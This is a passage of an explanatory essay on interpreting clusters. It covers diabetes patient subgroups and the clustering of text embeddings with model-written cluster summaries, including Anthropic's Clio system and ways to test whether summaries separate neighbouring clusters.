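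Defenders of the subgroups can reply that a model for kidney disease predicts only kidney disease, while a subgroup label gives information about several complications and about what has gone wrong in the body. A 2021 study partly supports this. It found that the subgroups differ in their genetic associations, and that the best-known risk gene for type 2 diabetes was not linked to the insulin-resistant group. This support is limited because the clustering used estimates of insulin production and resistance. Genes influence both, so the subgroups would differ genetically even if they were not separate types.

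In 2022, another group of researchers placed more than 23,000 Scottish patients on a continuous branching structure instead of in separate clusters, and found that the risks of complications varied along it. A doctor can then see when a patient lies between two extremes. But a position on this structure takes more explaining than a named subgroup, which is probably one reason subgroups remain attractive.

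The dispute is therefore more about what the centroids should be used for than about whether they describe the patients. The centroids are a reasonable summary of how newly diagnosed patients differ, but Dennis and colleagues found that the measures used to compute them are usually better at predicting what will happen to an individual patient.

### Clusters of text with summaries written by a model

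Analysts usually cluster texts by their embeddings. The individual numbers in an embedding have no names, so readers can't interpret a centroid or a decision tree built from them. Analysts must instead show example texts or have a language model summarize some of them.

Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, does this on a large scale to study how people use the company's chatbot, Claude, without staff reading the conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation, and the system embeds the descriptions and groups them with k-means. A model then writes a title and a summary for each cluster. To make the summary specific, the system gives the model texts from the cluster together with similar texts from outside it. The system also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy.

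These contrasting texts help because a summary can be accurate without distinguishing a cluster from its neighbours. Suppose one cluster contains complaints about late parcels and its neighbour contains complaints about damaged ones. "Customers complaining about deliveries" describes both clusters accurately but doesn't tell them apart. A model given only the first cluster has no information showing that lateness is what separates it from the second.

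Anthropic tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics and reported that it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the steps work together when the data contain topics. The test doesn't show what the system writes about a cluster with no common theme, because the artificial conversations were designed to contain topics. K-means can return such clusters, and a fluent model can usually find something in common among any 20 texts.

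A summary can also miss a minority of a cluster's texts because the model reads only a sample. If 5% of the texts concern a second subject, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none of them, and a random sample of 50 has an 8% chance. In a cluster of 10,000 conversations, that 5% is 500, and they may be the ones an analyst looking for rare misuse most wants to find. Showing the model the texts nearest the centroid instead makes a miss more likely, because texts on a second subject tend to lie farther out.

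The remedy is to test a summary the way Ofek and Somech tested rules. The analyst gives a reader or a second model the summary and new texts from the cluster and its closest neighbours, without the cluster labels, and asks which texts fit the summary. If 90 of 100 texts from the cluster fit and 60 of 100 from its neighbours do, the summary has a coverage of 0.90 but a separation error of 0.40, because 60 of the 150 texts that fit come from neighbours. The parcel summary would fail this test but pass one that used unrelated texts as outsiders.

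The protocol in *ProxAnn* comes close to this test. A second language model costs less than a human judge, but it may share the biases of the model that wrote the summary. If both tend to describe texts by subject when the embedding grouped them by tone or length, the second can rate a summary highly even though it has little to do with why the texts were grouped.
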